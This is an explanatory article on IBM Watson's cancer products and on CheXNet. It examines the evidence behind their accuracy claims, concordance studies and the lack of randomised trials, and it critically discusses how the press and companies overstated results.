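Like the foreign reporters, 佐々木 and 内野 (2017) got the chemotherapy wrong. Their article, *これからのがん治療にはAIとスパコンが欠かせない*, was based on an interview with the head of the institute's own genome centre, and it too said that anticancer drugs had brought no improvement. This may be closer to the correct account than it seems, because if the drugs killed the leukaemia cells but the marrow did not recover, the treatment had worked against the cancer and the patient was still ill. But a reader who is told only that the drugs failed will picture doctors treating the wrong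 disease with no result until a computer corrected them.

Other writers generalized from this single case. *Watson Proving Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Cancer* (Feldman, 2016) makes a general claim in its headline, but its evidence is this one woman. IBM did something similar. Business Insider's *How IBM Watson saved the life of a woman dying from cancer* reports that David Kenny, general manager of IBM Watson, told a New York conference that the woman had received her leukaemia diagnosis six years earlier and turned out to have two strains of the disease. Neither detail matches the doctors' account. Kenny added that "about one third of the time, Watson is proposing an additional diagnosis", but did not say how many cases this covered or how many of the extra diagnoses were right.

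### Which Watson it was

IBM used the name Watson for several medical products, and the one in Tokyo was a genomics tool, not the treatment adviser IBM was selling to hospitals. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Sequencing* (Imoto, 2017) identifies the institute's system as Watson Genomic Analytics, later renamed Watson for Genomics, and states that the institute installed it for research. The same group's annual report, *Division of Health Medical Data Science* (Institute of Medical Science, University of Tokyo), also names Watson for Genomics. IBM named it on its own blog too, writing that the Tokyo doctors had treated the patient "with the help of" the tool, a much more accurate description than Kenny's.

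Watson for Genomics started from a list of mutations. To produce it, a sequencing machine read the DNA of the patient's cancer, and a supercomputer compared it with a reference genome to find the differences. Watson then matched those differences against more than 20 million research abstracts, 15 million drug patents and several cancer databases, and ranked the mutations most likely to be driving the cancer, along with drugs that might act on them. In an example from 佐々木 and 内野, it reduced 4,237 candidate mutations in a line of bowel cancer cells to 12 genes. The ten minutes in the news stories covered only Watson's matching and ranking. With the type of sequencing the woman had, the institute needed at least five days to get from sample to result.

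Yokoyama, one of the institute's doctors, said that the tool could not diagnose disease, among other limits, and warned that its answers were meaningless without specialist knowledge.

| System | What went in | What came out | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Genomics | Mutations found in a patient's cancer | Likely driver mutations, with drugs and trials | The Tokyo institute and other research centres |
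| Watson for Oncology | A patient's medical details | Treatments in three colours, with supporting articles | More than 50 hospitals by 2017 |
| Oncology Expert Advisor | Records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients | Treatment advice and matching clinical trials | A pilot at MD Anderson in Houston |

Readers had little chance of telling the two products apart. The Conversation told the Tokyo story and then moved straight to "similar work" at Memorial Sloan Kettering, as if the woman's recovery were evidence for both.

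### How Watson for Oncology worked

The fullest description of the treatment adviser comes from an investigation by the health news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. (The reprint gives the original date as September 2016, but STAT published it in September 2017, the month in which Respectful Insolence's *IBM Watson* (2017) discussed it as news.)

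A hospital first gave Watson the patient's details. If Watson was connected to the hospital's electronic records, it could extract much of this information from doctors' notes, but a clinician had to check the result. MM+M reported that Watson also flagged contradictions, such as a nurse and a laboratory recording different sizes for the same tumour. Hospitals without the connection had to type everything in, which took a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida about 90 minutes a week.

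The user then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The system displayed the recommended treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red. It also searched the medical literature for studies that supported the recommendation and attached them.

A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, not the studies, had determined the colours by deciding which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment each kind of patient should have. STAT's reporters watched three of them work through bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. One question was what to recommend when the cancer had persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, complained that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but they had to choose a colour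 anyway. In later sessions the team would reinforce these choices with the hospital's real cases. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, estimated in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* that each case took a doctor five to seven minutes to explain.

Watson learned which treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, but its training did not include what happened to their patients afterwards. Its output therefore contained no information about whether those patients lived longer as a result. Watson had no way to calculate the chance that a plan would work best for a patient, although SiliconANGLE had described it in 2013 as rating plans by "their percentage chance of delivering the optimal patient outcome".

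The sales pitch relied heavily on the medical literature. *Watch IBM Watson Suggest Treatments for a Cancer Patient* (Hackett, 2016) opened with the correct point that no human could read all of it. But the articles were added afterwards to support treatments the trainers had already chosen, and sometimes they didn't fit. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson would recommend drugs called taxanes for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had. He doesn't normally use taxanes in such cases, and the system could not explain why it had suggested them.

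Training by hand was also slow. After nearly six years, the system covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said the treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had recently changed worldwide in a single week, and Watson could not "turn around on a dime like that".

There is a reasonable case for building an adviser this way. Seidman called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that where no trials exist, the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients is the next best guide. A general doctor who sees two cases of a rare cancer a year might do well to copy a specialist at a leading hospital. But such an adviser is very different from a computer that has read everything and worked out the answer, and IBM did not make the difference clear. When STAT asked about the bias, Deborah DiSanzo, head of IBM's Watson Health division, replied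 that the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later claimed she had been talking about Watson in general.

### Who bought it, and why

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. Only two were in the United States, and sales were stronger in India and Southeast Asia. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and some also paid for consultants or for linking Watson to their medical records.

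Some buyers misunderstood what they had bought. Jupiter's head of thoracic oncology told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

Other buyers had practical reasons. S.P. Somashekhar, of Manipal Hospitals in India, said his tumour board, the specialists who meet to decide patients' treatment, had no time for five out of every six cases, and Watson could give an opinion on those in seconds. A Taiwanese hospital liked having survival figures without needing to search for them. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors and Watson's recommendations on a large screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme there, said this made it harder for senior doctors to overrule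 junior ones against the evidence. He also gave a reason unrelated to how well Watson worked, which was that artificial intelligence was coming to every field of medicine, so "why don't we just start early?"

The strongest case for a benefit came from Mongolia. UB Songdo Hospital in the capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering could well be better than that of a generalist with little cancer training. But a bad recommendation was also least likely to be caught there. The account comes from Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at a Thai hospital whose company owned most of UB Songdo. He gave no figures on how the patients did.

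Watson often added little in hospitals with specialists. STAT's reporters watched Jupiter's oncologists discuss a 73-year-old with lung cancer, for whom Watson recommended a chemotherapy they had already chosen. One oncologist said the recommendation made him more confident in the choice. A hospital in Copenhagen decided not to buy Watson after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. In other countries, this rate of agreement, known as concordance, was as high as 96% for some cancers.

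IBM had not run a clinical trial, and according to Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who has written a book on AI in health care, neither American nor South Korean regulators required one. Choi thought a trial would have been a bad business decision, since a marginal result would hurt a product that hospitals were already buying. American law was also becoming more favourable to IBM. According to 佐々木 and 内野, an act signed in December 2016 eased the rules for software that recommends treatments, provided that clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation. Kang's experience with taxanes suggests that such a review could be difficult with Watson.

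Norden, who had left IBM in August 2017, defended the lack of a trial. He said that many accepted medical practices have never had one, and that nobody has needed a randomised trial of parachutes because their value is intuitively obvious. He called bringing the best information to a medical decision "a no-brainer".

The first part of this is true, but the analogy is poor. Nobody needs a trial of parachutes because we already know that almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies. A patient at Jupiter without Watson would have had an oncologist, and probably the same chemotherapy. When the likely gain is small, only a careful comparison can show whether it exists. The analogy fits UB Songdo better, but even there patients without Watson would have seen a doctor. Norden also assumed that Watson supplied the best information, which a trial would have tested.

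### MD Anderson

IBM's partnership with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was Watson's most visible early project in medicine. It began in 2012 and aimed to build the hospital its own advisory tool, the Oncology Expert Advisor, starting with leukaemia. Early coverage was enthusiastic. Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* began with the *Jeopardy!* win and presented the Houston tool as a prominent example of what such computers could do for patients.

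By early 2017 the project was on hold. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* reported that a university audit, made public on 31 January, found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million and bypassed the university's purchasing rules. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, most of the agreements with IBM and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was to write a business plan, had not gone through competitive bidding.

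The audit behind the $62.1 million figure examined procurement, and an IBM executive was right to tell BioWorld that it was "not an assessment of the technology". People often cite the figure as proof that Watson didn't work, but it isn't evidence either way. The Houston project was also separate from Watson for Oncology, so even a clear technical failure there would not have settled whether the product on sale was any good.

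The project's leader, Lynda Chin, is a better source on the technical problems. She told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes, was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The worst obstacle was a shortage of data. Chin wanted Watson to find groups of patients who responded to a treatment in the same way. This would have required learning from patients' outcomes, which Watson for Oncology did not do. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few, and that there was no network of hospitals to supply more.

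IBM also had an accuracy figure for the Oncology Expert Advisor. In June 2017 BioWorld reported that the system had achieved "almost 90 percent accuracy", without explaining what counted as accurate or how many cases the figure covered. An IBM spokeswoman said the company was working with MD Anderson to publish the results.

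## What studies of Watson found, 2017 to 2023

IBM had announced accuracy figures for Watson without publishing the cases behind them. In 2017, hospitals that used Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, began publishing figures along with the number of cases they were based on. Most of these figures measured how often Watson's recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's own doctors.

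To run a concordance study, researchers collect cases that a hospital's tumour board has already decided. Staff enter each case into Watson without the board's choice of treatment. Watson sorts the possible treatments into green, orange and red, and the researchers check which colour the board's choice received, if any. Most studies count green or orange as agreement. Red counts as disagreement, as does a treatment missing from Watson's list.

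This is a cheap first test, and it is safe because no patient's treatment depends on it. A system that often contradicts good specialists on routine cases probably isn't ready for use, but a high rate of agreement is harder to interpret.

### The Manipal study

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India, which was already a Watson customer. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's recommendations with those of the hospital's tumour board for 638 breast cancers. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

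The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson assessed all the cases in 2016. At first they agreed on 73% of cases. Changes in treatments and guidelines in the meantime could have caused some of the disagreements, so the board carried out a blinded second review of the disputed cases. Agreement rose to 90% according to The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016*, a report from a conference that December, and to 93% according to the 2018 paper.

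IBM's blog post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* presented the rise from 73% to 93% as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. This claim has some merit, since the rise means that the board moved to a treatment Watson accepted in about 127 of 172 disputed cases. Because the review was blinded, the board was presumably not just deferring to Watson.

The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera pointed out that the board reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could not fall. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, argued that the board would surely have changed its mind about some of the other cases too. If it had moved away from Watson's options in a tenth of those, the final figure would have been 86%. Coiera therefore used the earlier 73% instead of the 93%. Even the 73% includes orange matches, and the paper does not state how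 many orange options Watson listed per patient. A long enough list will nearly always contain the board's choice. Watson's green option matched the board's decision in 46% of cases.

Coiera also criticized the study for leaving out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. Another of Coiera's complaints was that two doctors read the records and picked out the facts Watson needed, which may have been the harder part of the job, and nobody checked whether both would have entered the same case in the same way.

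Coiera was right to reject the 93%, but the 73% is probably too low, since it compares Watson's 2016 advice with some decisions made two years earlier. The true figure lies between the two, and finding it would have required a second review of all 638 cases. The 46% is also a harsh measure, because breast cancer often has several acceptable treatments.

The ASCO Post also reported much lower agreement for some groups of patients: 45% for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, and 35% for cancers without high levels of HER2, a protein that some drugs target. These figures almost certainly come from the first comparison, not the one that found 90% agreement overall. Agreement in non-metastatic cancer was "nearly 80%", so the average across metastatic and non-metastatic cases could not reach 90%. With the 514 localised and 124 metastatic cancers listed in the conference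 abstract, that average is 73%. In the 2018 paper, agreement was still lower for stage I and stage IV cancers than for those in between, but receptor status (which includes HER2) made no difference.

S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study, attributed the low figures to the many treatments available. Agreement was 68% for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three usual drug targets and, he said, have fewer treatment options. If he is right, agreement depends partly on the number of options, regardless of how good the advice is.

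In its post, IBM defended the 45% differently, writing that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had overridden sound recommendations to suit individual patients, such as a woman who wanted a treatment that would spare her hair until after her daughter's wedding. Such cases are real, but if agreement shows that Watson is right and disagreement shows only that the patient had special needs, no result could count against Watson.

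### Agreement at other hospitals

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson agreed with the doctors in 52.74% of cases when only its green (recommended) treatments counted as agreement, and in 81.52% when orange (for consideration) treatments counted too. The first figure covers 2,463 cases in all nine studies. The second covers 1,807 cases in eight, because a Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients did not report orange matches separately. In the seven studies with complete data, the figures were 55.18% and 84.12%, so the gap is about the same when both figures cover the same cases. In almost 10% of the cases in those seven studies, the doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson advised against.

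The 81.52% figure seems to be a mistake, since the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 84%. A bigger problem is that the pooled result includes the Manipal result. Manipal supplied 638 of the 890 breast cancer cases, and Zhou and colleagues must have used its count from after the second review, because the number of agreements they report for the 890 cases would otherwise be impossible. With the first-round count, the overall figure would be about 7 percentage points lower.

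Agreement also varied a lot between cancers.

| Cancer | Cases | Agreement, green or orange | Agreement, green only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal | 148 | 90% | 82% |
| Breast | 890 | 89% | 61% |
| Lung | 374 | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 107 | 58% | 30% |

Some of the drugs Watson recommended were not sold in China, and others cost more than patients could pay, so many disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. For lung cancer, one Chinese team calculated that adding two widely used local drugs to Watson's options would raise agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

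Other disagreements are more informative about Watson. Zhou and colleagues describe a lung cancer patient who also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination because of one poor kidney test result. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and used the combination.

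A later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026), found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. A company could advertise almost any figure in that range by choosing which study to cite. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (2023) lists a figure close to Watson's highest, 93.2%, for MATE, a much less famous breast cancer adviser.

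The Copenhagen hospital that turned Watson down had tested it on 31 invented patients. Its doctors fully agreed with the advice in about a third of cases, found it tolerable in another third and thought it seriously flawed in the rest. They believed Watson's American trainers gave too much weight to American studies. With only 31 cases, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%, but even 50% is far below the figures IBM advertised.

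A Dutch study supports the doctors' explanation. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) tested Watson on 190 synthetic cases of colon cancer after surgery, designed to cover every branch of the Dutch treatment guideline. In 36% of them, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not call for, and in another 51% it offered such chemotherapy for consideration. When the researchers compared Watson's advice with the main American guideline instead, they found no such cases.

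The cases covered every branch equally thoroughly, so rare situations made up far more of the test than of a hospital's work, and the 36% is not an error rate for real patients. Keikes and colleagues showed that Watson's advice on chemotherapy was American practice, which a Dutch hospital could have looked up itself. They did not judge which country's guideline was better.

### Why agreement is not benefit

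An adviser like Watson improves patients' treatment only when it disagrees with their doctors, is right, and persuades the doctors to change the treatment. An adviser that always agrees with a tumour board can't improve the board's decisions, and if the board is bad, it repeats the board's mistakes and makes everyone more confident in them. A concordance study counts every disagreement against the adviser, including those where following its advice would have helped.

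Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, took a better approach at a hospital in Thailand by having treatments rated for acceptability. The raters found Watson's option, the doctors' option or both unacceptable in 30% of cases. In 32 cases they found both options acceptable but different, and they preferred Watson's in 18 of these, about as many as expected by chance.

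In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, Martin, Ruta and colleagues measured how often Watson changed specialists' minds on 213 past breast cancer cases from Guy's Cancer Centre in London. Two teams, each consisting of an oncologist and a surgeon, decided every case, then saw Watson's options and could revise their decisions. One team changed its mind in one case and the other in three, a total of 4 changes in 426 decisions. The paper concluded that Watson offered the teams "minimal clinical benefit".

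Watson matched the hospital's best practice in 85% of cases for the overall plan (such as whether to give chemotherapy) and 70% for the specific treatment. These rates rose to 92% and 89% after the researchers adjusted for four differences between American and British practice. They reclassified disagreements as agreements without retraining Watson, so the adjustment could only raise the rates, as at Manipal.

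The most striking evidence in Watson's favour came from a study in Qingdao, China. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied 235 patients with stomach cancer. Watson's recommendations matched the treatment given to 128 patients (54.5%), who survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the other 107. After adjusting for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, the researchers estimated that the first group died at 0.37 times the rate of the second.

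The study compares patients whose treatment happened to match Watson's list with patients whose treatment didn't. Doctors entered the cases only after the patients had been treated, so nobody followed Watson, and the study doesn't show that following it nearly doubles survival.

Those two groups differed from the start. In the agreement group, 21% of patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the other group, and fewer patients in the agreement group had cancer in many lymph nodes. Adjusting for stage removes some of this difference, but patients at the same stage can still vary in how far the disease has progressed and what treatment they can afford or tolerate. A patient with a typical cancer is likely to get a standard treatment that Watson lists and may well live longer on any treatment, while a patient with unusual problems is more likely to need a treatment that Watson doesn't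 list.

The paper's account of the treatments also weakens the case that following Watson's advice improved survival. Of the 107 patients in the disagreement group, 55 received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson could not recommend. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that it is about as safe and effective as the alternatives. If they are right, about half of the disagreement group got treatment as good as Watson's, so the use of treatments Watson left out is unlikely to explain such a large gap in survival. It would have taken a randomised trial to find out whether Watson helped.

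### Speed

Even if Watson didn't improve any decisions, it could be useful if it saved specialists' time. The ASCO Post reported that at Manipal, gathering and analysing the data for a case by hand took 20 minutes at first and about 12 with practice, while Watson took a median of 40 seconds. A Chinese study in Zhou's review found that Watson saved 8.2 minutes per case.

The 40-second figure is hard to reconcile with Coiera's account of two doctors entering the data by hand. In the Dutch test, which used short, invented cases, entering each one took 10 minutes at first and about 1.5 minutes after 20 cases. Even so, a few minutes a case would matter to a tumour board like Manipal's, which had no time to discuss most of its patients.

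The London researchers' more ambitious idea was to let Watson handle the simple cases without discussion by the full board. They wrote a short set of rules, based on facts such as the patient's age and the cancer's stage, to decide which cases were safe to send to Watson. The rules sent it 40% of cases for a treatment plan, and Watson's adjusted advice matched best practice in all of them.

This is the most promising use of Watson in any of the studies, but the perfect score is based on only 16 cases. Those were the only ones of the 213 whose plan still disagreed with best practice after the adjustment, and the rules kept all of them away from Watson. Sixteen successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The researchers also built and tested the rules on the same patients, which makes such rules look better than they are. They called for a study on new patients before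 any hospital used the method.

### Where there is no specialist

The other good reply to the argument about agreement is that most of the tests were in hospitals with specialists, who had the least to gain from Watson. UB Songdo in Mongolia had no oncologists, so even an adviser that agreed with a good tumour board only 80% of the time could have been a large improvement there.

McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, came closest to testing this. They took 88 breast cancer cases from a cancer centre in New Jersey and asked doctors there to choose treatments for some of them, before and after seeing Watson's options and data on how similar patients had been treated. The three breast cancer specialists chose a green or orange treatment 89.7% of the time without Watson and 88.5% with it. Among ten doctors who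 specialised in other cancers, the rate rose from 75.5% to 95.3%.

However, the doctors were scored on how well they agreed with Watson, so their scores would have risen in the same way if Watson's advice had been bad and they had copied it. Several authors worked for IBM or for Cota, which supplied the data on similar patients.

The result is still mildly encouraging, because the unaided specialists picked a treatment that Watson accepted in about 88% of their decisions, so a doctor who moved towards Watson was usually moving towards the specialists as well. But the other doctors ended up closer to Watson than the specialists were, which suggests that they accepted some advice a specialist would have rejected. In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old woman with a small, hormone-sensitive tumour, while two of the specialists chose hormone treatment. The centre's oncologists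 had already noticed that Watson recommended more aggressive treatment for older women than they did. A doctor who rarely sees breast cancer would be less likely to notice this.

Cancer doctors in New Jersey are not much like generalists in Mongolia, who may not be able to get the drugs Watson recommends. Doctors in large Chinese hospitals often couldn't get them. The case for using Watson in places like UB Songdo was reasonable, and IBM could have tested it by comparing patients' outcomes at hospitals with and without the system. No such comparison seems to have appeared.

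### The 2018 documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slide decks from the summer of 2017. According to the opening of STAT's article, quoted in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting Watson around the world. IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented the slides. Someone with the same title had written the blog post defending the Manipal results, eighteen months before STAT's report.

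According to the slides, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the problem was Watson's training. IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had reportedly used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and the opinions of a few specialists instead of guidelines. McNamara and colleagues give a larger number for breast cancer, more than 550 test cases. Both accounts may be true if other cancers got much less attention.

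The example that news outlets repeated was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, described in Slashdot's *IBM Watson Reportedly Recommended Cancer Treatments That Were 'Unsafe and Incorrect'*. Watson suggested chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about severe or fatal haemorrhage. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) described the case as if a real patient had received this advice, but the man was probably not real. A spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering told Gizmodo that the hospital believed the recommendation was part of testing the system and had not gone to an actual patient. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, also noted that no patients had been harmed.

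Watson's most famous failure spread much as its most famous success had. The case became more dramatic as reporters passed it on, and nobody knew how many recommendations the unsafe ones came from. IBM replied that Watson had helped care for 84,000 patients, but that figure measures how much hospitals used the system, not how often its advice was good.

The bleeding case is still more informative than a typical anecdote because it shows that Watson could miss a danger printed in the drug's own warnings, which a simple automatic check would have caught. A hospital would want to know that before relying on the system, even if the error was rare. The customers' complaints also suggest that some of the bad advice came up outside testing.

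### Tests of Watson for Genomics

The tool that helped the Tokyo leukaemia patient had a better record, although the evidence is again mostly about agreement with experts. In *Evaluating Clinical Genome Sequence Analysis by Watson for Genomics*, Itahashi, Kondo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the tumours of 198 patients at Japan's National Cancer Center Hospital. Experts there had already judged whether each of 785 mutations was likely to be driving the cancer. Watson made the same judgement for 89.8% of them, and a version released less than a year later reached 94.5%. Six of the paper's authors worked for IBM.

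The overall figure is flattering because most of the mutations were harmless or of unknown importance. Of the 257 mutations that the experts considered harmful, the first version identified 206, or 80%. The ones it missed included a mutation in the gene EGFR that is a well-known target for lung cancer drugs. The later version corrected that error and many others, but disagreed with the experts on nine mutations where the first version had agreed.

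The researchers worked with IBM's staff to review the 80 original disagreements between Watson and the experts. Few of the treatment studies did this. The researchers judged that Watson had probably been wrong in 46 cases and the experts in 2, and that the rest were mostly matters of opinion or of how cautious to be. Watson also proposed 88 of the 104 targeted treatments the experts suggested, plus another 225. Some of those extra options may have been valuable, but the study did not test whether any would have helped a patient. Watson's search for clinical trials covered only the United States.

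The University of North Carolina ran a larger study, which Patel, Michelini and colleagues reported with IBM in *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*. It examined what Watson could add to an expert panel's work, a more useful question than how often the two agreed. The study covered 1,018 cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UNC researchers find Watson for Genomics tech useful for identifying potential therapies*. CancerNetwork's *Cognitive Computing Gives Precision Cancer Care a Boost* reports that in 96 of them, or about 9%, Watson found a mutation that doctors might be able to act on where the panel had found none.

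The comparison gave Watson an advantage because Watson analysed the cases later than the panel did. William Kim, one of the researchers, was impressed that it had matched a patient to a trial that opened only a week or two before the analysis. The panel could not have known about that trial when it first reviewed the case. Computers are good at the tedious work of keeping up with new trials, so this may be a real strength, but a fair test would have had the panel review the cases again when Watson did.

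The findings came too late for most of the patients, who had died or no longer had active cancer, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *How Watson Can Help Pinpoint Therapies for Cancer Patients*. The article also reported that the researchers sent results for 47 patients to their doctors. The outcomes of those 47 patients would have been better evidence than any rate of agreement, though there would still have been no comparison group.

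### The end of the product

None of the nine studies in Zhou's review assigned patients at random, and no randomised trial of Watson for Oncology seems to have been published. Nobody has therefore shown whether patients did better or worse because their doctors used it.

IBM appears to have discontinued both Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics around the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. The sale included medical databases and imaging software, and closed in mid-2022. Francisco Partners named the business Merative.

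## Radiologist-level claims and tests at other hospitals, 2016 to 2022

While doctors in New York were teaching Watson their preferred treatments, other researchers had more success with programs that learn to read medical images from thousands of labelled examples. In 2016 a Google team reported that one could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast that computers would soon outperform radiologists, and in 2017 a Stanford group announced that its program beat them at detecting pneumonia.

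The radiologist-level claims came with a published number of test cases, which IBM's 90% figure for lung cancer did not. The doubts were about where those cases came from and what counted as a right answer.

### How a network learns to read X-rays

The usual program is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of simple calculations and outputs a probability, such as 0.8 for pneumonia. The output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a formula compares the output for each image with the image's label and calculates a penalty, typically minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The training program then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of images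 many times.

Researchers keep two groups of patients out of training, one to choose which version of the network to use and the other to test it at the end. Under this procedure, the network will still learn any pattern in the image that lowers the penalty, whether or not the pattern is in the lungs.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a 121-layer network trained in this way. They started from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. Only about 1% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, so a network could have kept its penalty low by always predicting no pneumonia. To prevent this, they weighted the penalty so that an X-ray with pneumonia counted roughly 80 times as much as one without.

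The X-rays came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had released 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. Software had labeled the images by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 conditions, and no doctor had reviewed the images again to label them. The Stanford group counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia if the software had found pneumonia in its report. CheXNet therefore learned to predict what a radiologist's report would mention, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the patient had pneumonia.

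### What CheXNet beat

For the comparison with people, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays. The researchers scored the radiologists and the model with F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that show the disease. A reader with 50% sensitivity and 33% precision gets an F1 of 0.40.

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was narrowly statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

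No one knew which of the 420 patients actually had pneumonia, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet against the labels of each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against those of the other three and CheXNet. They then averaged each reader's F1 scores. These averages therefore measure agreement, like concordance in the Watson studies. F1 between two readers is the same whichever of them counts as correct, so the published figures imply an average F1 of about 0.37 between radiologists and 0.435 between radiologists and CheXNet.

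The radiologists agreed with CheXNet more than with each other. This is an achievement, but it doesn't show that CheXNet was better at finding pneumonia. A network trained on reports by many radiologists will tend towards their average opinion, and individuals usually agree with an average more than with each other.

The radiologists also had much less information than usual. They saw only a frontal image, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and they knew nothing about the patient. CheXNet had no patient information either, but it had not been trained to use any. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both restrictions. They noted that a radiologist who sees a shadow on the lung and knows the patient has a fever and cough will write "pneumonia", but without knowing the symptoms might choose a vaguer term such as "infiltration". Infiltration was a separate box on the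 test's form, so a radiologist who ticked only that box was counted as having seen no pneumonia.

The paper's abstract nevertheless described an algorithm that detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", and that version spread. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) reported that CheXNet could predict pneumonia with a better score than "a group of experienced radiologists", and mentioned none of the restrictions. Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, who had co-written a review of such comparisons, told Fortune (2020) that many had an "artificial, contrived nature". He also thought such comparisons were pointless because doctors would still check any serious finding.

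### The same design at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the CheXNet design and tested it across three hospital systems. They used the NIH images, 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

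The performance measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The NIH-trained network scored 0.750 on new NIH patients, close to the 0.768 the Stanford group had reported for CheXNet.

| Trained on | New patients, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
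|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, the network did significantly worse on patients from a hospital it had not trained on. Both exceptions were in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate drop.

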